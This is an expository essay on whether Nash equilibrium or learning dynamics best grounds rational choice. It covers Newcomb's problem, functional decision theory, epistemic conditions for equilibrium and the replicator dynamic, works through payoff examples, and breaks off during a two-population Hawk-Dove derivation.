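# Equilibrium or Learning Dynamics as the Core of Rational Choice, and the Case of Functional Decision Theory

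## The question and the concepts it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. Much of the work in both fields states a condition that a final choice, or combination of choices, must meet, and counts agents as rational when they meet it. The best known of these conditions is Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which each player does as well as possible given what all the others do. Other theorists start with a rule by which agents learn, imitate or think a problem through, and then work out where the rule leads. It often leads to an equilibrium, but it can also lead elsewhere, and under some rules the agents never stop changing their choices.

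The mathematics is fairly settled, but its bearing on rationality is still disputed. A theory of ideal choice may need to explain how agents reach equilibrium, or that explanation may matter only to biologists, economists and others who study agents that fall short of the ideal.

### An exchange on LessWrong

A short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, sets out the dispute. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, posted there on 22 January 2025 by a group that included the philosophers Aydin Mohseni and Daniel Herrmann, describes two lines of argument about when to expect players to end up at a Nash equilibrium. On the "high rationality road", the theorist imagines players with unlimited reasoning power, who have beliefs about the game, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on, perhaps without end. Under suitable conditions, such players can deduce a Nash equilibrium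 and play it. The post mentions three conditions: the players revise probabilities and maximise expected payoff as Bayesians do, they start from the same prior probabilities, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

The "low rationality road" begins with simpler agents, who copy whoever seems to be doing well or repeat what worked last time. The post finds that adaptive populations reach Nash equilibria in many games, but can also drift away from one or cycle forever. It concludes that "the process, not just the endpoint, is what matters."

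A reader posting as Kenny2 accepted the findings but asked what they were supposed to prove. Someone who already thinks that dynamics matter will take them as a sign that the equilibrium concepts leave something out. But Kenny2 observed that many people who write about rationality seem to treat the equilibrium concept as the core of the matter and the dynamics as only a suggestive way of motivating it. For them, a population's failure to reach the equilibrium doesn't count against the concept. Kenny2's example was functional decision theory, which its defenders sometimes present as "that decision theory that a perfectly rational agent would opt to self-program", with the proviso that no agent has to actually reprogram itself. Kenny2 asked whether any argument would persuade such people that dynamics bear on rationality itself, and do more than predict where limited agents will get stuck.

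The authors granted that results about agents of low rationality give no compelling argument against the thesis that highly rational agents do, or should, converge to Nash equilibrium. Testing that thesis requires modeling highly rational agents directly. They listed some work of this kind, and its results are mixed. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players who are uncertain about one another will approach Nash play over a long repeated game, so long as their prior beliefs do not rule out what may in fact happen. In 2001, Foster and Young described games in which rational players cannot learn to predict one another and so do not converge. These games are close to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Whether highly rational agents converge to equilibrium therefore remained an open question.

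### What agents do, what they ought to do, and why

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "rational". *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* begins by distinguishing the descriptive use of an equilibrium concept, for how agents behave once their behavior has settled, from the normative use, for how rational agents ought to behave. The post keeps to the descriptive use, but Kenny2 was also asking what justifies the "ought".

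One of the post's own examples is the rule of the road. When everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left does worse, so keeping right is an equilibrium. Anyone can check from the roadside that drivers in a certain country keep right, and few would dispute that a driver there ought to do the same. The disagreement is about why she ought to. An equilibrium theorist can say that keeping right is best given what the others do, and that the history of the arrangement makes no difference. A theorist who puts the process first can answer that keeping left would be just as good an equilibrium, so being an equilibrium cannot be the driver's whole reason. The driver also needs grounds for expecting the others to keep right, and she got those by watching traffic. The equilibrium theorist may accept this but hold that what a driver knows about traffic is an input to the theory of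 rational choice, not part of it.

Two people can agree on every fact about learners, and even on what an ideal agent should do, and still disagree about why the agent should do it. This makes the dispute hard to settle by example. A demonstration that some population never reaches equilibrium shows what agents do, but it bears on justification only with an extra premise connecting the norm to the learning process. So far, no one has given the equilibrium theorist a reason to accept such a premise.

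### Games, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player's payoff represents everything that player cares about in the outcome, including any concern for other players. A strategy may be a single action or a random mixture of actions, such as playing each move in rock-paper-scissors with probability 1/3.

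In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. Against a cooperator, defection earns 5 and cooperation earns 3, while against a defector they earn 1 and 0. Defection is therefore the best response in both cases, and it remains so when the player is unsure what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperation has an expected payoff of 3*p* and defection has an expected payoff of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is higher by 1 + *p*.

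A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. For two players, write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for their payoffs. The pair (*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) is a Nash equilibrium when

*u*₁(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂\*) for every alternative *s*₁, and
*u*₂(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *u*₂(*s*₁\*, *s*₂) for every alternative *s*₂.

An equilibrium is strict if any player who alone switched strategies would do worse, and weak if some player could switch and do equally well. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium, since a player who alone switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to mix evenly, and it is weak because every strategy does equally well against an opponent who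 mixes evenly. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix.

Many teachers move directly from this definition to a claim about what is rational. Kaznatcheev (2010), in a set of lecture slides titled *Evolutionary game theory and cognition*, describes mutual defection as "the rational strategy (or Nash equilibrium)" and mutual cooperation as the best outcome for the players taken together. Equating rational play with Nash equilibrium may be right in this game, because defection is the best response whatever the other player does, and a player can see this without knowing how the other thinks. In most games, however, the best response depends on what the others do, so a player must form some view about them before choosing it.

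The definition does not include how she does so. It is a set of inequalities that involve no time, learning or thought. In *Paradoxes and Problems in the Causal Interpretation of Equilibrium Economics*, Dogra (2024) similarly observes that an equilibrium assumption in an economic model posits relations between people's beliefs and their behaviour without describing any process that would cause those relations to hold. Dogra is concerned with economists who read a causal story into such models and get misleading predictions from it. The observation also applies to the normative case, but an equilibrium theorist might not see it as an objection, because a standard can be correct even if it doesn't include a way to meet it.

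### Learning dynamics, fixed points and stability

A learning dynamic adds a rule that the inequalities leave out, for how strategies or beliefs change over time in response to payoffs or experience. Theorists have most studied the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The name comes from biology, but the same equation describes the average course of several other processes, including imitation of successful neighbours and a simple form of individual trial-and-error learning.

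Suppose that a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and that a fraction *x* of its members cooperate. Cooperators earn 3*x* on average and defectors 1 + 4*x*, by the same arithmetic as before. Under the replicator dynamic the cooperators' share then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*).

This rate is negative for any *x* strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines. The rate is zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so both are fixed points, meaning states that the dynamic leaves unchanged.

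A fixed point is stable if nearby states do not move away from it. Universal cooperation is unstable. If one in a hundred members of the population defects and the rest cooperate, the defectors earn 4.96 on average and the cooperators 2.97, so the population moves away from cooperation permanently. Universal defection is stable. If one in a hundred cooperates and the rest defect, the cooperators earn 0.03 on average and the defectors 1.04, so the cooperators' share shrinks back towards zero.

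Universal cooperation is a fixed point of the replicator dynamic, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. The dynamic works by copying, and where nobody defects there is no defector to copy. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a different operation, which replaces each player's strategy with a best response to the others. Having no reason to change strategy is therefore distinct from not changing it, and whether the two occur in the same states depends on the game and on the rule by which agents change.

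In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium analysis and learning dynamics both lead to defection, provided that at least some players defect at the start. Theorists who disagree about the core of rational choice therefore have no reason to disagree about this game. They have reason to disagree only where learning does not lead to equilibrium, or where it is unclear what a player should take as given when working out her best response, as in Newcomb's problem.

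### Newcomb's problem

In the problem, a single chooser faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if he expects her to take that box alone. She believes his forecast is right nine times out of ten, whichever choice she makes.

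| | Opaque box empty | Million in opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| **Take opaque box only** | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this case to set out two rival rules. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, is the rule to choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the world. To apply it, the chooser weighs each outcome by the probability of the state *given the act*. With money as the measure of value:

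- Opaque box only: 9/10 × $1,000,000 + 1/10 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 9/10 × $1,000 + 1/10 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

A follower of EDT takes one box, and for these sums would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. In the version that Huttegger takes from David Lewis, the states are full hypotheses about what causes what. They lie outside the chooser's control, and she weighs outcomes by the same state probabilities whichever act she is considering. Let *q* be her probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Taking that box alone is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of *q*. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both adds $1,000 whatever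 the predictor predicted, so a follower of CDT takes both.

Both sides understand the set-up. A defender of CDT agrees that one-boxing is evidence that the box contains a million, but denies that producing good evidence is a reason to act. A defender of EDT can agree that the contents are fixed, but point out that people who take one box can expect to leave with much more money.

EDT and CDT also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma when the players are exact copies of each other. The copies will almost certainly make the same choice, so EDT compares the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection and favours cooperation. CDT treats the copy's choice as outside the player's control and favours defection, which gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Problems like these, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice as well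 as on the choice itself, are called Newcomb-like problems.

They also give a reason to apply the argument about process to a single agent. Huttegger remarks that deliberation, thinking a matter through over time, has had only a minor part in modern theories of choice. In these theories, the agent maximises expected value given her current beliefs and desires, and any thinking happens before the theory applies. This is awkward in Newcomb's problem, where a chooser who notices that she is leaning towards one box has learned something about what the predictor probably did. That information may change what she thinks best, and so change which way she leans.

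### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output that would be best for its decision function to give wherever that function is computed, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. FDT has low standing among philosophers. A referee for a philosophy journal recommended major revisions to their paper, but the editors rejected it. The referee's report, later published as *On Functional Decision Theory*, tries to explain why FDT has trouble gaining a hearing in academic philosophy and, separately, why it is wrong.

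Kenny2's remark concerned a defence of FDT based on self-programming, in which an agent replaces its decision rule with another that it judges better by its present rule. According to this defence, a perfectly rational agent would write FDT into itself if it could, so an agent should follow FDT now, whether or not it has ever rewritten anything. This is like finding the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma by inspecting the payoff table, without waiting for anybody to play. But the payoff table is complete from the start, whereas an agent about to rewrite itself has to judge the candidates by the rule it already has, and the defence as Kenny2 reports it doesn't specify that rule.

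## The view that equilibrium defines rational choice

Players in a game can learn a theory of how rational players behave and use it to predict one another, so the theory has to remain correct after they have learned it. The main argument for Nash equilibrium as a standard of rationality starts from this requirement and does not address how the players came to know the theory. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* calls the conclusion that rational players will play a Nash equilibrium "the central dogma of game theory".

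### A theory that every player knows

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an early version of the argument in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They imagined a complete and fully convincing theory of two-player zero-sum games. A player who knew this theory would have to assume that her opponent had found out her strategy, since the opponent would also know the theory and know that she'd be unwise to ignore it. So a satisfactory theory must recommend strategies that remain good when the opponent knows them.

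The economist Eric van Damme traced this history at a Nobel seminar, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994). He pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not extend the argument beyond two-person zero-sum games. They thought players in other games would form coalitions and make side payments. Nash could extend the argument because he set such deals aside. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) studies games in which each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others.

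Nash stated his own version in his doctoral thesis of 1950, in a section on interpretation that he left out of the published paper, as Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, recounts. (The same section contains another interpretation, in which large populations learn from experience.) For rational players who meet only once, the argument has five steps:

1. There is exactly one rational prediction of how rational players will play the game.
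2. The players can deduce this prediction, so each knows what the others will do.
3. A rational player chooses a best response to what she expects the others to do.
4. If the prediction assigned some player a strategy that was not a best response to the others, she would do something else, and the prediction would be false.
5. The prediction must therefore be a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a theory recommended rock to both players in rock-paper-scissors. Each would expect the other to play rock and would play paper, so nobody who believed the theory would follow it. Van Damme calls such a theory "self-destroying".

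The argument challenges people who prefer to start from learning. Rational players could read any prediction about where learning will take them, and if the predicted outcome were not an equilibrium, at least one of them would have a reason to depart from it. Nash's existence theorem ensures that every finite game has an equilibrium, so in those games it is always possible to predict one.

Giocoli reports a related defence, which the economist David Kreps attributed to most modern game theorists. If the players have agreed on how each will play, and nobody can enforce the agreement, it can last only if no player gains by breaking it alone. The agreement must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. Kreps acknowledged that this does not explain how the players came to agree, or what they should do if they never did. An agreement that meets this condition may still be unstable, because several players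 might gain by breaking it together.

The premise most open to doubt in Nash's argument is that there is only one rational prediction. In the rule of the road example, a theory might count both keeping left and keeping right as rational. A driver who believes this theory can't use it to predict which side other drivers will choose, and two drivers can both follow it and collide. Without a single prediction, the second step of the argument fails, and so does the rest.

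Nash allowed for this. As Giocoli explains, the argument in the thesis leads to what Nash called a "solution", which is stricter than an equilibrium. A game has a solution only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a player can replace her strategy from one equilibrium with her strategy from another and the result is still an equilibrium. This is true of every two-person zero-sum game but not of the driving game, where the drivers crash if one takes her strategy from the keep-left equilibrium and the other takes his from the keep-right equilibrium. The driving game therefore has no solution in Nash's sense, and his argument supports only the claim that if a theory known to everyone recommended a single outcome for the game, that outcome would be an equilibrium.

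### What follows from knowing that the others are rational

In the late 1970s, game theorists began to ask whether players could reach equilibrium without a ready-made theory to consult. They treated each player as a Bayesian who assigns probabilities to what the others will do, just as she might to rain, and who is rational if she maximises her expected payoff given those probabilities. They then asked what else the players must know or believe for equilibrium to follow.

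An obvious candidate is common knowledge of rationality. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits this definition, now standard, to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer.

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what common knowledge of rationality implies when the players also know the game. Their procedure first deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. A player who knows that the others are rational will give no probability to their deleted strategies. This may leave some of her own strategies without a supporting belief, so the procedure deletes those too, and it repeats until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining strategies are called rationalizable. In the prisoner's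 dilemma only defection remains, so the result there agrees with Nash equilibrium.

It does not agree in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to mix evenly, but every choice is rationalizable. Row can show heads because she expects heads from Column. She might expect heads because she thinks he expects tails from her. He might expect tails because he thinks she expects tails from him, and she might expect that because she thinks he expects heads from her. He would expect heads if he thought she expected heads from him, which is where the chain began. The chain can repeat forever, and every choice in it is reasonable given the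 beliefs behind it. Row may show heads while Column shows tails, each certain of winning. One of them is mistaken, but a mistaken prediction about another person is not in itself irrational.

In *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*, a reply to the economist Kenneth Binmore, Dekel says that few people before Bernheim and Pearce seem to have noticed that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium* that players who know the others are rational do not necessarily coordinate their expectations.

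### What a common prior adds

Players have a common prior if their probabilities differ only because they have different information. In 1987 Robert Aumann showed that if players have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over the players' actions. If a mediator drew a recommended action for each player from this distribution and told each player only their own, no player could expect to gain by deviating alone.

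Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can yield or go.

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers yield, only the first goes, or only the second goes. The mediator then privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to go can infer that the other will yield, so going gives her 7 and yielding would give her 6. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding gives her an average of 4 and going would give her 3.5. In both cases obeying gives the higher payoff, so neither driver has a reason to disobey.

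Yet this is not a Nash equilibrium. Each driver goes a third of the time, so if they chose independently, they would both go and crash one time in nine, but with the mediator they never crash.

In Aumann's theorem, whatever each player has privately seen or thought takes the place of a mediator's message. A player may take the same action in several circumstances. She is rational in each of them, so the action is best given her information each time, and it must also be best on average across them. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Since the players share a prior, one joint distribution satisfies the condition for all of them.

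Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the bridge example shows that some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Writers often miss this difference. For example, *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives conditions for deducing a Nash equilibrium that guarantee only a correlated one. The two coincide in matching pennies, because the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly, but they differ in many other games.

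### What players must know to reach Nash equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) look for the weakest conditions that guarantee Nash equilibrium. They begin with an observation that nearly restates the definition: if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium.

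The main results are about players who are unsure what the others will do. Game theorists traditionally read a mixed strategy as deliberate randomization, which is puzzling in a game like matching pennies. If Column mixes evenly, both of Row's choices are equally good, so she has no reason to randomize. Aumann and Brandenburger adopt a later reading, originating with John Harsanyi, in which each player picks an action without randomizing and the mixture describes the *other* player's uncertainty about it. They call a player's probabilities for the others' actions her conjecture.

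For two players, the theorem is that if each player knows both payoff functions, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to know that the other knows these things, so common knowledge is not required.

The proof uses Aumann and Brandenburger's names for the players, Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational, so he gives positive probability only to actions of hers that are best responses to that conjecture. By the same reasoning, Rowena gives positive probability only to actions of Colin's that are best responses to his conjecture about her. Each conjecture, read as a mixed strategy, therefore contains only best responses to the other.

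Matching pennies shows how strong the conditions are. Suppose Rowena wants a match, Colin wants a mismatch, and Colin thinks she will show heads with probability 0.6. His best response is tails. Rowena knows what he thinks and that he is rational, so she is certain he will show tails, and her best response is also tails. But Colin knows that she is certain of this, so he can't think she will show heads with probability 0.6. The conditions can hold only if each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. The equilibrium is in these beliefs, and the theorem doesn't limit which sides the players show, because either side is then a best response.

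With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior, their conjectures must be common knowledge, and, as before, they must know one another's payoffs and rationality. One reason is that two players might have different conjectures about a third. But equilibrium can fail even when everyone agrees about each individual. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. Everyone thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the coins were independent, the bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But he has information that makes him think the coins will match with probability 3/4, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. Everyone is rational, there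 is a common prior and everyone knows everyone's conjecture, yet the shared conjectures about individuals are not a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium can fail here because the conjectures are not *common* knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show that adding any finite number of further levels of knowing what others know does not help.

You know another player's conjecture if you are certain, and right, about what he expects you to do. Knowing what he wants and that he reasons well is not enough. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how someone could have such knowledge with the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what they are, so she knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of the example, but it is telling that the knowledge that puts these two in equilibrium comes from past bargaining by other customers.

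### Plans for surprises

These results treat a game as if everyone chose once and at the same time. In a 1996 article on knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games, Robert Stalnaker considered players who move in turn. In such a game a strategy includes plans for situations that the player is sure will never arise. Whether those plans are rational depends on what she would believe if one of those situations did arise.

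A game that Nash used as an example and van Damme discussed at the seminar shows why plans of this kind matter. Each player chooses A or B, and the first player's payoff is listed first.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **First plays B** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Van Damme changed the game so that the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Suppose the second player plans to play A whatever happens, and the first player therefore plays A. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the first player expects −4 if she switches to B. But if she did play B, the second player would get −1 by sticking to his plan and 1 by abandoning it. The equilibrium therefore depends on a threat he would have no reason to carry out. Reinhard Selten excluded such equilibria by requiring that strategies also form an equilibrium in every part of the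 game that could be played separately, including parts the players do not expect to reach.

In this example, the second player can ignore why the first player surprised him because she has no more moves, but in a longer game he can't. If she makes a move that seems irrational, he might decide that it was a slip and that she will be rational from now on, or he might conclude that he was wrong to think she was rational. Stalnaker argued that knowledge of rationality does not settle which he should believe, and so does not by itself justify backwards induction, the usual method of solving such games by reasoning back from the last move. Dekel likewise notes that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backwards induction. An equilibrium theorist can add a rule for revising beliefs after a surprise, but this adds an account of how beliefs change to the theory of rationality.

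### Where the matching beliefs come from

These theorems show that players whose beliefs already fit together are in equilibrium. A critic can accept all of them and still object that they assume this fit, when how it comes about is what most needs explaining. Giocoli makes this complaint about game theory as a whole. Economists in the 1930s wanted to know how people revise their plans until the plans become compatible. Giocoli argues that Nash and his predecessors used equilibrium to avoid that question, and that this is largely why economists neglected Nash's idea for decades.

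The equilibrium theorist can again reply that a standard need not include a method for meeting it, just as a definition of valid proof doesn't explain how to find proofs. This reply works if the standard applies to something a player can get right or wrong. But Nash equilibrium is a property of a combination of strategies, and no single player chooses the combination. In matching pennies, if the player who wins by matching is sure her opponent will show heads, she meets every requirement on her own reasoning by showing heads. Whether the pair is in equilibrium also depends on what her opponent thinks. To call her irrational when they are not in equilibrium, the theorist needs a reason why rational players' beliefs must be consistent with each other.

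Some theorists justify equilibrium by assuming a common prior. Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Many Bayesians reject this because someone can maximise expected payoff with almost any prior. Even with a common prior, the argument supports only correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

Dekel has a different reply to critics who would replace these assumptions with a process. Binmore wanted game theorists to model players as computing machines and follow their thinking step by step. Dekel answers that such models also begin with assumptions, about the machines and how they adapt, which only intuition supports. That is a fair point against anyone who expects dynamics to provide a foundation free of assumptions. But Dekel also concedes that the Bayesian work has brought out how implausible the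 assumptions needed for Nash equilibrium seem, and his reply does not make them more plausible.

Aumann and Brandenburger claim less for their theorems than equilibrium theorists sometimes do. They describe their framework as a language for discussing what players do and believe, and say it does not prescribe anything. Binmore had complained that such frameworks leave no room for conscious choice, because a complete description of the world already includes each player's action. Aumann and Brandenburger reply that a player is free to do something else, in which case a different description is true. This answers Binmore's complaint, but it also confirms that the theorems do not settle what a player *ought* to believe before she chooses.

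### Choosing among several equilibria

Even players determined to play an equilibrium may not know which one to play. Suppose two people each demand a whole number of dollars from a pot of $100, and each gets what they demanded only if the total is no more than $100. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, and there are 101 such pairs. If one player demands $50 and the other demands $70, both get nothing, although each demand is part of an equilibrium. The uniqueness premise of Nash's argument therefore fails in an ordinary bargaining problem.

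One reply, which Giocoli takes from Kreps, is that there is often an obvious way to play, such as an even split. That helps when each player has grounds to think the others find the same thing obvious, but those grounds usually come from a shared culture or past experience. A theorist who wants reason alone to select the equilibrium needs something else. Nash tried adding slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible, then letting it shrink to zero. If the uncertainty is regular enough, the only equilibrium left is the one with the largest product of the players' gains. For two players who care only about money, that is the even split.

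Harsanyi and Selten wanted a method for games in general, and built their theory around Harsanyi's tracing procedure. It begins with preliminary probabilities for what each player will do, which all the players share. Each player plans a best response to these probabilities, but the plans usually don't fit together. The procedure then shifts weight gradually from the preliminary probabilities to the plans themselves. At a stage *t* between 0 and 1, a player values a strategy *s* at

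(1 − *t*) × (payoff of *s* against the preliminary probabilities) + *t* × (payoff of *s* against the others' current plans).

At every stage, each player's plan must be best by this measure. The measure depends only on the preliminary probabilities at *t* = 0 and only on the actual plans at *t* = 1, so the plans at *t* = 1 form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Nearly all games have just one continuous path from start to end, and Harsanyi devised a variant for the exceptions.

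Nash's example illustrates the procedure, with both players again choosing at the same time. The first player prefers A when she thinks the second will play A with a probability above 3/8. The second prefers A when he thinks the first will play A with a probability above 1/4. Suppose the preliminary probability of playing A is 0.5 for the first player and 0.3 for the second. Then the first player initially plans B and the second plans A. As *t* grows, the first player gives more weight to the second's plan, and her effective probability that he will play A rises as 0.3 + 0.7*t*. It passes 3/8 when *t* is about 0.11, and she switches to A. The second player would have switched to B at *t* = 0.5 if she had still been planning B, but since she has already switched, he stays with A. Both end up playing A.

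If the preliminary probabilities of A are instead 0.3 for the first player and 0.1 for the second, the initial plans are the same as before, B for the first player and A for the second. But this time the second player switches first, when *t* is about 0.17, and both end up playing B.

So the outcome depends on the starting point, and Harsanyi and Selten need a further rule to fix it. Their rule favours A in this game. So does a simple test that multiplies the amounts the two players would lose by departing alone from each equilibrium, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. The losses are 5 and 6 at A, with a product of 30, and 3 and 2 at B, with a product of 6. Nash had mentioned that players tended towards A in empirical tests. Van Damme said it was unclear that Harsanyi and Selten's definition was the right one for larger games, where other methods that agree with it in two-by-two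 games give different answers.

The tracing procedure is also a process, in which tentative plans change in response to one another until they settle. A and B both satisfy the definition of equilibrium, so if A is the rational choice and B is not, the reason has to lie in the starting point and the path. Harsanyi and Selten's stages are steps in an argument and take no time, so a defender could compare them to the steps of a long division, which nobody thinks are part of what makes the answer correct. But anyone can check a division by multiplying, without knowing how someone reached the answer, whereas checking against the definition of equilibrium can't show that A is right and B is wrong.

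## The view that learning and adaptation come first

The rival view also has a source in Nash's thesis. Kuhn and colleagues point out that two pages before the argument from rational prediction, Nash gave a "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium, in which the players don't need a theory of the game.

In the passage that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes, Nash imagines a large population for each position in a game. In matching pennies, one population plays Row and another plays Column, and each round randomly pairs a member of one with a member of the other. The participants need not know the whole game, or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only gather evidence about how well the available strategies do. Nash also assumes that each strategy has a stable average frequency in its population.

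Equilibrium follows from these assumptions. If the frequencies are stable, participants can learn how well each strategy does against them, and they will abandon any strategy that does worse than another. Every strategy still in use must then be a best response to the frequencies in the other populations. This is the definition of Nash equilibrium, with frequencies in place of probabilities.

The mass-action interpretation removes two difficulties in the argument from rational prediction. Players don't have to randomize, because a mixed strategy only describes the share of people who take each action. They also don't have to know what other players expect, because they learn from experience the information that Aumann and Brandenburger had to assume. But Nash assumed that the frequencies are stable. His argument shows that if learning settles, it settles at an equilibrium. Determining whether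 it settles requires a rule for how people learn.

### How copying leads to equilibrium, and away from it

Suppose that each member of a large population now and then picks another member at random and compares their average payoffs. If the other is doing better, she copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Write *x*ᵢ for the share of the population using strategy *i* and *π*ᵢ for that strategy's average payoff. Between any two strategies *i* and *j*, the net flow of people towards *i* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*π*ᵢ − *π*ⱼ). Adding up these flows over every *j* gives

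d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ − *π̄*),

where *π̄* is the average payoff in the whole population. This is the replicator dynamic in its general form. Wagner (2013), in *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium*, credits the link with this kind of copying to Dirk Helbing. The equation describes only the expected change, but in a large population chance makes little difference.

If a population is at a Nash equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same, so the replicator dynamic leaves it there. At any other fixed point, such as universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, some unused strategy would earn more than the average and would spread once a few people tried it, so the point is unstable. Every stable fixed point is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which someone who puts learning first can use to explain why equilibrium analysis works as often as it does.

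But it picks out other places too. In an example from *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, players choose A or B. Two players who both choose B get 1 each, and every other pairing pays nothing. If everybody plays A, nobody gains by switching alone, so all-A is an equilibrium, though a weak one. Now let a fraction *x* of the population play B. They earn *x* on average, because that is how often they meet each other, and the A players earn 0. The population's average payoff is *x*², so

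d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*x* − *x*²) = *x*²(1 − *x*).

This is positive for every *x* strictly between 0 and 1, so the B players take over however few they are at the start. The takeover begins slowly because B players seldom meet each other while they are rare. Starting from 1% of the population, they need about 103 units of time to reach 50%, and then fewer than 6 more to reach 99%.

A theorist could exclude all-A by accepting only strict equilibria, but that rule goes wrong in Hawk-Dove, a game about fighting over a resource.

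| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Let *x* be the share of hawks in a single population. Hawks earn −*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 − 3*x*, and doves earn 1 − *x*. The difference is 1 − 2*x*. With two strategies, the replicator dynamic is *x*(1 − *x*) times this difference:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*).

Hawks increase when they make up less than half the population and decrease when they make up more. Any population that contains both types therefore moves toward an even mix. This mix is a weak equilibrium because hawks and doves do equally well in it. Requiring equilibria to be strict would therefore rule out the one state that the population is sure to approach.

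Hawk-Dove also has two strict equilibria, in which one player is a hawk and the other a dove. A single population cannot reach them, because its members have no way to tell who should be which. But suppose that the contests are always between an owner and an intruder, and that owners copy only owners and intruders copy only intruders. If *x* is the share of hawks among owners and *y* the share among intruders, the equations become

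d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − 2*x*).

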